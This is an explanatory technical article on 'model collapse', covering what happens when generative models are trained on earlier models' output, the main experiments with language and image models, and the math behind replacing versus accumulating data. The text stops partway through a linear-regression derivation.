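# Training generative models on their predecessors' output: the data-feedback loop and the economics of synthetic data

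## How a model's output becomes the next model's training data

Generative models learn the statistical patterns in text, images or other data and produce new examples of the same kind. They include the models behind ChatGPT and image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Developers train these models largely on material collected from the web. People also post the models' output there, so each new model learns partly from the output of older ones, a cycle called the data-feedback loop. Laboratories also do this deliberately when they generate text with one model to train another. Training on model output can damage later models. Researchers call this "model collapse", though they disagree about what counts as damage.

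### Generative models and web crawls

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give the usual formal definition of a generative model. Real data are samples from an unknown probability distribution. A generative model is a second distribution with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the second distribution is close to the first. A new text or picture is a sample drawn from the model.

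In a language model, the distribution covers the next piece of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut to four words, the model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three quarters of an English word.

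The model learns its probabilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training. It repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous corpus, and an algorithm corrects its parameters after each batch of errors. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that comes next. Meta pretrained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Most of that text comes from web crawls, in which a program visits pages and stores them. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes its crawls for free, collected 2.16 billion pages for its October 2026 archive. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 479 million of the 2.10 billion pages in the June archive had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Developers clean such archives before training on them, but cleaning does not reveal who or what wrote a page.

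### Scraped unawares, or made on purpose

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it scraped model output unintentionally. It pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which DeepSeek's model may have picked up knowledge indirectly. The same thing had happened earlier with images. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found pictures by at least four older generators in LAION-5B, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Paying people for new text may not avoid the problem. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, point to evidence that paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk use language models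 to write it.

Alemohammad and colleagues list several other motives for producing synthetic data deliberately: convenience, privacy, the scarcity of real data in fields such as medicine, and the prospect of running out of real data altogether. A laboratory may train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", or have a model restate human documents in another form. In either case the laboratory knows which documents are synthetic and which model and settings produced them, and it can discard the bad ones. A developer who scrapes the web has none of this information. The two routes can also connect. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes how models trained on purpose-made data are deployed and produce more text, which may then become training data for their successors.

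### One round of the loop

Briesch and colleagues write the loop down as a short algorithm. Start with a set of real data and train a model on it. Sample new data from the model. Build the next training set from some combination of the samples and the earlier data, train a new model on that set from scratch, and carry on. Everything turns on the word "combination". Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, express it as a mixture:

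$$q_{\text{next}} = a\,m + b\,q_{\text{last}} + c\,q_{\text{real}}$$

Here $q_{\text{next}}$ is the distribution that supplies the next training set. The weight $a$ is the share drawn from the newest model, $m$, while $b$ is the share from the previous round's data distribution and $c$ is the share from the original real distribution. The three weights add up to 1.

Under *replace*, $a$ is 1, and each round's synthetic data replaces all earlier data. Under *accumulate*, the developer keeps all earlier data and adds the new synthetic samples. *Accumulate with fresh data* also adds new real data each round, and Briesch and colleagues consider it closest to practice.

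Suppose the loop begins with 100 documents written by people, and each model contributes 100 synthetic ones. In the regime with fresh data, people also write 50 new documents per round. After three rounds, the set waiting for the fourth model looks like this:

| Regime | Original real | Fresh real | From model 1 | From model 2 | From model 3 | Total | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
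| Replace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Accumulate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 75% |
| Accumulate with fresh data | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 550 | 55% |

If the loop continues and each model's output is added to the existing data, the synthetic share approaches 100%, although the original 100 documents stay in the set. If people also add one new document for every two from the models, the share levels off at two thirds. The size of the training set also matters, because a developer who can train on only 100 of the 400 accumulated documents, picked at random, gets about 25 real ones.

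According to the theory so far, as summarized in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), whether training on model output remains stable depends on how good the first model was, how much real data stays in the mix and how the training set grows. Even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

### Where each round loses information

If every model copied its training distribution perfectly, the loop would be harmless. Shumailov and colleagues name three reasons why it does not.

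The main one, which they call statistical approximation error, comes from finite samples. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. A sample of 1,000 documents from the model will contain one mention on average, but there is a 37% chance that it contains none. Under replace, neither the next model nor its successors can then learn that the disease exists. If the sample contains three mentions, the next model learns a frequency three times too high. Frequencies drift at random from round to round, and a frequency that reaches zero stays there. Larger samples slow the drift.

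Functional expressivity error occurs when a model's capacity is too limited to represent the distribution of its training data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate humps will be wrong however many data points there are, because it can have only one hump. On its own, this error distorts the data only in the first round, because each later model is trained on data from a single bell curve, which it can match.

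The remaining error, functional approximation error, comes from imperfect training. The training algorithm may favour some solutions over others, or the objective may reward something slightly different from a faithful copy. Unlimited data and capacity would not remove this error.

The errors interact. A more flexible model can fit the true distribution more closely, but it can also reproduce random quirks of its training sample, which then enter the next training set as if they were part of that distribution.

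### How sampling settings narrow the output

Developers seldom sample from a language model's raw probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* explains why in its chapter *Large Language Models*: each odd token in the tail is improbable, but together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences. The usual remedy is a setting called temperature. The model first computes a score $u$ for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a temperature $\tau$, the program divides the scores first:

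$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(u/\tau)$$

A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "all" in the earlier example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, while the probability of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" rises to 0.95 and "that" falls to almost zero. Truncation removes the less likely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, top-p sampling removes "that" from the example.

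This improves a single answer for its reader, but the effect compounds in a loop under replace. Even if a model had none of the three errors and learned its training distribution exactly, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 in every round would sharpen the previous round's probabilities further. The probability of "all" would rise from 0.44 to 0.59, then to 0.76, then to 0.92. After three rounds, the probability of "that" would have fallen from 0.08 to about one in a million. Xie and Hu accordingly count low temperature and tight truncation among the ways rare cases vanish from the next training set.

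In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, replacing the training data each time with the previous model's output. Error rose faster when they sampled that output at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When Alemohammad and colleagues set comparable controls on image generators to favour quality, the images stayed realistic for longer but lost variety sooner.

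### Test loss and scaling laws

Test loss measures how badly a model predicts real data that its developers kept out of training. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. In the example, the loss is 0.82 if "all" comes next and 2.53 if "that" does. The test loss is the average over all the held-out text, and lower is better. It estimates what theorists call population risk, the expected loss over the whole real distribution. Common cases dominate test loss because it is an average. If a model's loss rises by 3 on tokens that make up a thousandth of the text, the model has become useless on those tokens, but its test loss has risen by only 0.003.

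A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts test loss from model size, amount of data and training compute. For data alone, a common form is $L(D) = E + B\,D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the loss that would remain however much data was used, and $B$ and $\beta$ are estimated from measurements. If $\beta$ were 0.3, ten times the data would halve the gap between the loss and $E$. Jurafsky and Martin cite a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues derived in 2022 for dividing a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens, under which both should grow with the square root of compute. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires ten times as much text, which is a large part of why developers generate synthetic text.

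### Eight meanings of model collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse by hand and found eight different definitions, which fall into three families. Many of the papers never defined the term, and some switched between definitions.

Three of them concern test loss, or its theoretical counterpart, population risk. A model has collapsed if:

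1. its loss rises catastrophically, though papers often leave open how much that is;
2. its loss rises at all, compared with training on real data alone;
3. its loss grows without limit as the rounds go on.

Another four concern the shape of the distribution that the model has learned. Here collapse means that:

4. variance shrinks towards zero, until the model produces nearly the same thing every time;
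5. whole clusters of the real data disappear or blur into one another;
6. the tail disappears, so that the model handles only common cases;
7. the model produces things that the real distribution does not contain.

The last concerns the value of more data:

8. the scaling law changes, so that additional data no longer lowers the loss as real data would.

The same result can meet some of these definitions of collapse but not others. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators on a fixed set of real photographs plus the output of earlier models. The error, measured as a distance between generated and real images, had doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They reported collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues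 point out that the two teams disagreed about the second and third definitions, not about the data.

Quality can improve while variety falls. Briesch and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 true logical expressions, such as "not ( True and False )". Under replace, every expression the model produced was true by the sixth round, but by the 39th it was producing only one expression. A check for correctness alone would have shown steady improvement after the first round. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) raises the same objection to definitions based on loss, which signal failure but tend to hide how the distribution has deformed. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest tail risk, the expected loss on rare cases alone, as one measure that can reveal such damage when the overall average holds steady.

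Retraining can also distort a model's distribution by widening it. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and retrains them each round on a mixture of fresh real data and their own samples. When 90% of the mixture was synthetic, the distribution spread out over the rounds, so a test for vanishing variance would have missed the distortion.

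Whether a model trained on its own output collapses can depend on the measure, even when the model is a single bell curve. Suppose we fit the curve to a sample, draw a new sample of the same size from it, and repeat. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit, so the process collapses by both measures. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the growing distance to drift in the mean rather than to the loss of the tails. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, then showed that in almost every individual run the distance settles at a finite value. The expectation still diverges because increasingly rare runs stray increasingly far.

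Whether a model counts as collapsed also depends on what it is compared with. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* counts a model as collapsed if its risk is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. A model trained on the 400 accumulated documents in the table might well have a lower test loss than the first model, which had only 100, but a much higher loss than a model trained on 400 documents written by people. Whether the 300 synthetic documents did harm therefore depends on whether the developer could have had 300 human-written ones instead.

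## The first experiments: language and image models retrained on their own output

In 2023 two groups of researchers tested the data-feedback loop on neural networks, one mainly with text and the other with images. The text experiment appeared in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, and *Nature* published a revised version in July 2024. The text group first called the effect "model dementia", but changed it to "model collapse" after hearing that the name trivialised dementia. Both groups also analysed the loop on a bell curve, a case simple enough to explain what goes wrong in a few lines of algebra.

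### A language model trained on its own continuations

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, less than a three-thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model. To limit carbon emissions, they did not train a model from scratch in every round. Instead they fine-tuned OPT-125M, training the already pretrained model further on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles containing about two million tokens.

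The researchers fine-tuned a first model on the real WikiText-2 articles, then ran nine rounds of the loop. They cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and gave each block to the current model, which wrote the next 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which together made a synthetic dataset as large as the original. A model without any error would have reproduced WikiText-2. The researchers ran the sequence five times with different random seeds.

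They tried two regimes. In the first, a form of the replace regime, they kept no original text and trained each model for five passes over its data. In the second, they added a random 10% of the original text to every round's training set and trained each model for ten passes. Because the number of passes also differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text.

The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the test loss, on WikiText-2 articles held out of training. A model with a perplexity of 34 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. The researchers reported that models trained on synthetic data with no original text did worse by 20 to 28 points. A news summary, *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*,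 gives 53 for the ninth round. The researchers saw only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original text in the mix.

Converted back to test loss, the model's score fell from 4.74 to 3.53 after fine-tuning on real articles, then rose to about 3.97 after nine rounds without original text, undoing a little over a third of the gain.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that this curve does not look like a collapse. Perplexity rose at first, then fell a little and levelled off at about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, an increase of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 in test loss. They see no sign of error growing without limit, or of lost tails or clusters. They conclude that the result counts as collapse under only one of the eight definitions in use, which is that later models produce text the real distribution does not contain.

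Shumailov and colleagues had partly conceded the point in the introduction to their preprint, where they wrote that fine-tuned models, unlike models trained from scratch, show only "early signs" of collapse. That remark does not appear in the main text in *Nature*. They also changed the abstract, attributing irreversible defects to "use of model-generated content" in the preprint and to "indiscriminate use" in the published article.

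### What the later models wrote

The deterioration was more visible in the output than in the perplexity. One prompt was a passage about who designed the towers of English parish churches. The first model continued it with text about Revival architecture and muddled dates. After one round of training on synthetic text, the continuation placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth round it was a list of languages, and by the ninth a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

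To measure this drift, Shumailov and colleagues used the first model, which was trained on real articles, to score the sequences that its successors generated. More and more sequences had low perplexity, meaning that the first model could predict them easily. But a growing tail of sequences also had very high perplexity, and the researchers describe some of these as samples the first model would never have produced. They show this tail in histograms but give no percentage for it. "Never" is too strong if taken literally, because a language model gives every token some probability, however small.

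Repetition was an obvious possible cause, since the synthetic text contained many repeated phrases and small language models produce repetitive text anyway. The researchers therefore ran the loop again with a penalty on repeats. The penalty led the models to produce less probable continuations, the next models were trained on this worse text, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

Some features of the set-up made the loop milder than the label "no original data" implies. The prompts in every round came from WikiText-2, so human text kept the models close to the subject matter of the test. The researchers also used real validation articles to choose the best-performing model as the base for later rounds. They noted that collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

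The way they generated text had the opposite effect. They used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step, extends them, and outputs the most probable one at the end. Like a very low temperature, this removes unlikely wording before the next model trains. Alemohammad and colleagues describe the experiment as free of any bias towards quality over variety, but that description overlooks the beam search.

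Shumailov and colleagues concluded from these results that developers need lasting access to the original data and a continuing supply of human-written text. They also argued that whoever had crawled the web before model output spread across it would have a "first mover advantage", and suggested that companies share information about where text comes from. The experiment is stronger evidence for the need for real data than for any forecast about the web, where some human text remains available when each new model is trained.

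### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A bell curve has two parameters, its mean $\mu$ and its variance $\sigma^2$. When each round's data replaces the previous round's, we estimate both from $n$ samples drawn from the previous curve. The model has the right shape and the estimates come from exact formulas, so the only source of error is the finite sample.

Take the mean first. The average of $n$ samples misses the mean of the curve they came from by a random amount, whose expected square is $\sigma^2/n$. The next round starts from the wrong mean and adds a new error that is just as likely to go either way. The expected squares therefore add up, and after $T$ rounds

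$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_T-\mu)^2\big]=\frac{T\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With 100 samples a round, each round adds a hundredth of the original variance to the expected squared error of the mean, so after 100 rounds that error equals the original variance. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, derive this sum for a distribution whose variance is known and fixed. It also holds when each round re-estimates the variance, provided the estimate is unbiased (right on average), which requires dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$.

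The variance behaves differently. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages exactly 1, so the average over many runs of the loop never changes. But a typical run does not follow the average. If a quantity rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, 99% of it is left, and over many rounds such losses compound. For 100 samples a round and an original variance of 1, the algebra gives approximately:

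| Rounds | Expected squared error of the mean | Average fitted variance | Median fitted variance | Runs with a variance below the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 59% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.00004 | 99% |

After 1,000 rounds, nearly every run has shrunk almost to a point, and a few very wide curves hold the average at 1.

A drifting mean and a vanishing variance are separate failures. The drift puts the model's output in the wrong place, while the loss of variance makes all its output alike. In the distance that Shumailov and colleagues used for their proof, each failure has its own term:

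$$(\mu_T-\mu)^2+(\sigma_T-\sigma)^2.$$

Only the first term can make the expected distance grow without limit. The second term averages at most $2\sigma^2$, because the average of $\sigma_T^2$ stays at $\sigma^2$.

In most runs the shrinking variance even halts the drift, because samples from a narrow curve lie close together and their average hardly moves. This is why the distance settles in Ott's result. Xu and colleagues find the same gap between average and typical runs in the variance itself. When the mean is known, the expected squared error of the fitted variance is

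$$\sigma^4\left[\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)^{T}-1\right].$$

For 100 samples and 100 rounds, this is about 6.2 times $\sigma^4$, and it grows without bound as the rounds continue, even though the probability that the variance is close to zero approaches 1. They caution that these expectations average over infinitely many hypothetical repetitions of the loop, whereas a developer trains only a limited number of successive models.

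Larger samples slow both failures. In simulations of up to about 1,000 rounds, Shumailov and colleagues saw marked changes in the mean and spread unless they drew around 100,000 samples or more per round. The expected error of the mean stays finite over endless rounds only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. Xu and colleagues give the example of doubling the sample each round, which limits the total squared error to $2\sigma^2/n$, twice the error of the first fit, where $n$ is the size of the first sample. If $n$ is 100, though, the twentieth doubling requires about 105 million samples. Biased estimates require even faster growth.

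Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that if the sample size $n$ stays the same, the curve's standard deviation reaches zero after roughly $n$ rounds. They study the maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides by $n$ and so shrinks the variance by an extra 1% a round when $n$ is 100. Their result is best taken as a time scale, because even with this extra shrinkage, the median variance after 100 rounds is still about 13% of the original.

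Words disappear in a similar way. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each model exactly copies the word frequencies in its training sample, only one word eventually remains, and each word's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency. Suresh and colleagues add that the time it takes to forget a word is approximately proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. A name that occurs only three times is therefore likely to be forgotten quickly, even if the corpus contains trillions of tokens.

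Shumailov and colleagues also tested models more complex than a single bell curve but simpler than a language model. They fitted a mixture of two bell curves to two clusters of points. The fitted shape was clearly wrong by round 50 and had shrunk almost to a point by round 2,000. An image model trained on handwritten digits produced blends of all the digits after 20 rounds.

### Faces, digits and the choice between quality and variety

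Alemohammad and colleagues trained every model from scratch, which Shumailov and colleagues had not done with language. Their main model was StyleGAN2, a face generator, which they trained on 70,000 photographs reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. They also trained a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. They compared three loops:

- *Synthetic only*: each model after the first trains on images from its predecessor, which is replace.
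- *Original plus synthetic*: the first model's real images stay in the training set. For the faces, the output of all earlier models stayed too, as under accumulate.
- *Fresh data*: each model trains on new real images plus images from its predecessor.

The team scored the results with three metrics. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares an image-recognition network's responses to real and synthetic images, and a lower score is better. Precision, a proxy for quality, is the share of synthetic images that lie close to real ones. Recall, a proxy for variety, is the share of real images that fall within the range of the synthetic ones.

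They also controlled a setting they call sampling bias, written $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, images are sampled from the model as it is. Lower values produce more typical images, and at 0 the output would have no variation. For StyleGAN2, $\lambda$ is the truncation setting that people already use to get better-looking faces.

In the loop with only synthetic data and $\lambda=1$, FID rose while precision and recall fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger in each round. The pattern may come from the network's architecture, so random sampling error was probably not the only cause. A bell curve refitted to 70,000 samples each round would barely change in five rounds, but a face generator can go wrong in far more ways, and a flaw built into the network shifts the output in the same direction every round.

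Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.7 for the faces, or 0.5 for the digits, raised precision, but recall fell faster than with unbiased sampling and FID still rose. With unbiased sampling, the digits were illegible by the tenth round, and their ten clusters had merged into one. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the digits stayed readable, but the model had narrowed to roughly one way of writing each.

The bell curve explains this trade-off between quality and variety. With sampling bias, each round also multiplies the expected variance by $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.7$ only about 17% of it would remain after five biased rounds. The changes in the mean shrink just as quickly, so with 100 samples the total expected squared error of the mean never exceeds about a thirtieth of the original variance. A developer who checks only whether individual images look right would therefore favour the setting that reduces variety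 fastest.

The choice of measure for variety matters. When the team ran the loop on a mixture of 25 clusters, clusters disappeared over 2,000 rounds. The overall variance did not track this loss smoothly, because it can stay large when the few remaining clusters lie far apart. Recall followed the loss more closely.

Keeping the original photographs in the training data slowed the deterioration. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real images can only delay the deterioration, not prevent it, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues dispute that reading because the FID levelled off. For the digits, training on output from all earlier models did less harm than training on output from the latest model alone.

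Adding fresh real images in each round changed the outcome. With 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones per round, the digit model's FID settled at the same level whether the first model had started with 2,000 real digits or 3,000. The long-run result depended on the supply of real and synthetic data in each round and on the sampling bias, not on the quality of the first model. In bell-curve simulations with fresh data, moderate amounts of synthetic data improved the results.

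The team named the condition "Model Autophagy Disorder", or MAD, after mad cow disease, and warned that models without enough fresh real data are "doomed" to lose quality or variety. Their measurements across several kinds of image model support this for the loop with only synthetic data. The warning that the whole internet's data could be poisoned goes well beyond those measurements, because the outcome depends on how much new human material people keep adding.

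### Restarting from the base model or inheriting its successor

In a fine-tuning loop, a developer can start every round from the same pretrained model, so that only the data carry errors forward. Alternatively, each round can continue from the previous round's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that errors pass through both the data and the weights. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran both versions for 50 rounds on the same material.

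The researchers took 1,000 64-token passages of technical documentation and had the current model write one continuation of each. The next model then trained on a fixed-size mixture of these continuations and the real passages. After each round, the researchers asked the model the same questions and used the same encoder to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the spread of the embeddings indicates how varied the answers are.

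Their main measure is the logarithm of a determinant, which corresponds to the volume that the answers fill in this 384-dimensional space. It fell by 151 when every round restarted from the base model and by 1,537 when each round inherited the previous weights. If these drops are divided evenly over the 384 dimensions, the variance in each dimension fell by about a third in the restarted loop and about 98% in the inheriting loop.

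The decline in the restarted loop was also gentle. A straight line fitted to it drops by 0.94 a round, or 47 over the 50 rounds, which suggests that much of the total loss of 151 came early. Some of that loss may be an effect of fine-tuning itself, since the researchers counted from the base model before any fine-tuning. In the inheriting loop, the decline sped up around round 20. The researchers interpret this as the point when whole types of answer began to disappear.

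Gu and colleagues also computed a more cautious measure, which allows for the worst case about answers outside the observed sample. It fell by 142 in the restarted loop but by 2.4 in the inheriting one, and at times it rose. They interpret the disagreement between the measures as a sign of early collapse, and their theory explains how the cautious measure can miss a contraction. Still, the tenfold difference depends on one of the two measures and on one collection of text. Neither measure is a test loss, so the experiment shows that answers became more alike but doesn't show how much worse the model became at predicting real documents.

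The comparison offers a possible reason why perplexity levelled off in the original OPT-125M experiment. Shumailov and colleagues expected fine-tuning to cause only moderate change because it keeps a model near its pretrained state. That state retains much of what the model learned from human text, even if the latest synthetic dataset has lost some of it.

### One model or several

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeated the OPT-125M loop with inherited weights and ran the same test on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. They again used WikiText-2 and beam search, with blocks of 128 tokens and two fifths of the articles, and ran ten rounds. With a single model and no original text in later rounds, perplexity rose rapidly.

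They mainly wanted to know whether several models would degrade less than a single model. They divided the articles among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same pretrained model. After each round, they pooled the synthetic text from all the copies, shuffled it and divided it equally among them again. The total amount of data stayed the same, so with 16 models, each trained on only a sixteenth of it.

The single model did best at the start because it had the most real text to learn from. The group of four models had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds, for both OPT-125M and GPT-2. The group of 16 started badly and then improved. When the researchers extended the OPT-125M loop to 20 rounds, the optimal number of models kept rising.

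In the single-model loop, the larger OPT-350M began with a lower perplexity than OPT-125M but deteriorated more sharply. The best group size over ten rounds also rose from 4 to 16. This suggests that scale alone will not solve the problem, though 350 million parameters is still very small by current standards.

Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real articles in each round helped, especially with the single model. Changing the sampling temperature helped less. A temperature of 0.5 gave almost the same results as beam search, and 1.0 improved the single model marginally. At 2.0, perplexity rose sharply in the early rounds.

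Hodel and West propose two explanations for the advantage of groups. Models that have learned from different articles make different mistakes, so one model's output can still contain something useful for another. A model in a large group also trains on less synthetic text per round, which does less damage once that text has become bad enough. This second effect is unrelated to diversity, but the basic design does not separate the two. In follow-up tests, neither the amount of training data nor overfitting fully explained the differences between groups. Diversity is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, but the experiment does not establish how large a part.

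## Keeping the old data: the TinyStories experiment and the bounded-error proof

In the loops that deteriorated fastest in 2023, each round's synthetic data replaced all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested what happens if developers keep the old data instead. They pretrained series of small language models from scratch and found that test loss rose when new synthetic data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data. They also proved, for a much simpler model, that error with accumulated data never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error. Other researchers have since worked out how far the result extends, and it does not cover some kinds of damage.

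### Small language models trained on children's stories

TinyStories is a collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level, totaling about 470 million tokens. Language models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write simple, coherent English from it, so researchers can pretrain one after another without much compute. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from models.

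Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters and versions of Llama 2 with 12, 42 and 125 million. Each model trained for a single pass over its data. The researchers then sampled a new dataset from it, as large as TinyStories, and trained a new model from random starting weights. They ran the loop under both replace and accumulate, with these test losses:

| Model | Sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 10, replace |
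|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 1.0 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.0 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Loss rose under replace for every model and fell slightly under accumulate. By the eighth round of replace, the largest model's stories contained invented words such as "possibilitant".

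The fourth model under accumulate trains on four times as many tokens as the fourth under replace, so the comparison is not quite fair. The researchers therefore ran a third loop, in which all the data came from the latest model but the dataset grew as fast as under accumulate. The 9-million-parameter model still got worse, reaching a loss of 2.18 in round 4. The extra volume accounts for about a third of the gap between replace and accumulate, and the older data for the rest. The researchers also varied how long the first model trained, in case a poor first model had made the later ones worse, but the pattern stayed the same.

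One pass is too little training for these models, so the small improvement under accumulate does not show that the synthetic stories contained anything new. In a run on a fifth of TinyStories, loss fell from 2.56 for the first model to 2.28 after three rounds of adding synthetic stories. Training the first model for three passes over the same real stories instead gave a loss of 1.99, with somewhat less training than the synthetic rounds used.

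Temperature made a large difference under replace but almost none under accumulate. With samples drawn at 0.3 under replace, the loss reached 9.85 in round 10, a perplexity of about 19,000, up from 6 in the first round. A simple calculation suggests why temperature mattered so little under accumulate. Suppose a quarter of the training stories are originals and a model learns the whole mixture perfectly. It then gives each original story at least a quarter of the probability that a perfect model of the originals would give it. Its loss over the entire story is higher by at most ln 4, or 1.39, which is 0.007 per token for a 200-token story. Yet three quarters of the stories it generates would resemble the narrow synthetic ones. Test loss can therefore stay low under accumulate while the output loses much of its variety.

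### Molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. They started from 40,000 known shapes and ran eight rounds. Test loss stayed roughly constant when they added each round's synthetic shapes to the earlier data. When they replaced the earlier data instead, test loss jumped the first time the model trained on synthetic shapes and hardly rose after that. This pattern looks more like a one-time error from the model's limited capacity than a buildup of random errors.

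For faces, the researchers used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. It can also produce new faces from random numbers. They trained it on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs, and generated 163,000 new images per round. When each round's images replaced the earlier data, the models ended up producing essentially a single face.

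Even when data accumulated, the face model's test loss rose from round to round, although far more slowly than when new data replaced old. The generated faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. When given real photographs to compress and rebuild, the same model still reproduced glasses and hats. The researchers suggest that such details had come to take up a smaller part of the space from which the model draws its random numbers. The model could still represent rare cases but had almost stopped generating them, so it had collapsed by the definition that concerns the tail of the distribution.

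Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention contrary evidence from Martínez and colleagues, whose image models deteriorated quickly even though data accumulated. This seems to have happened only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the collection already held.

### Why the error stays bounded

Linear regression is simple enough to show why keeping the old data protects later models. Each example has a list of $d$ features, $x$, and a label, $y = x\cdot w^* + \varepsilon$, where $w^*$ is the true list of coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates $w^*$ from $n$ real examples by least squares. Later rounds use the same features, but the new labels are the latest model's predictions plus fresh noise with the same variance.

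The first estimate misses the truth by an error $e_1$ that comes entirely from the noise in the labels:

$$\hat w_1 = w^* + e_1.$$

If the features are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the expected squared size of this error is

$$A=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}.$$

Under replace, the second model treats the first model's coefficients as the truth and adds an error of its own, $e_2$. The third adds $e_3$, and so on, so after $T$ rounds

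$$\hat w_T = w^* + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_T.$$

The errors are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up to an expected error of $T\times A$. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already proved this result.

Under accumulate, the model fits all $T$ batches at once. Because every batch has the same features, the joint fit is simply the average of the fits to the separate batches. The average over the first $T-1$ batches is the previous model, $\hat w_{T-1}$. A fit to the newest batch alone would give $\hat w_{T-1}+e_T$, because the previous model produced its labels. Together,

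$$\hat w_T=\frac{(T-1)\,\hat w_{T-1}+\left(\hat w_{T-1}+e_T\right)}{T}=\hat w_{T-1}+\frac{e_T}{T}.$$

The error from round $i$ thus enters with a weight of $1/i$, and its expected square with a weight of $1/i^2$:

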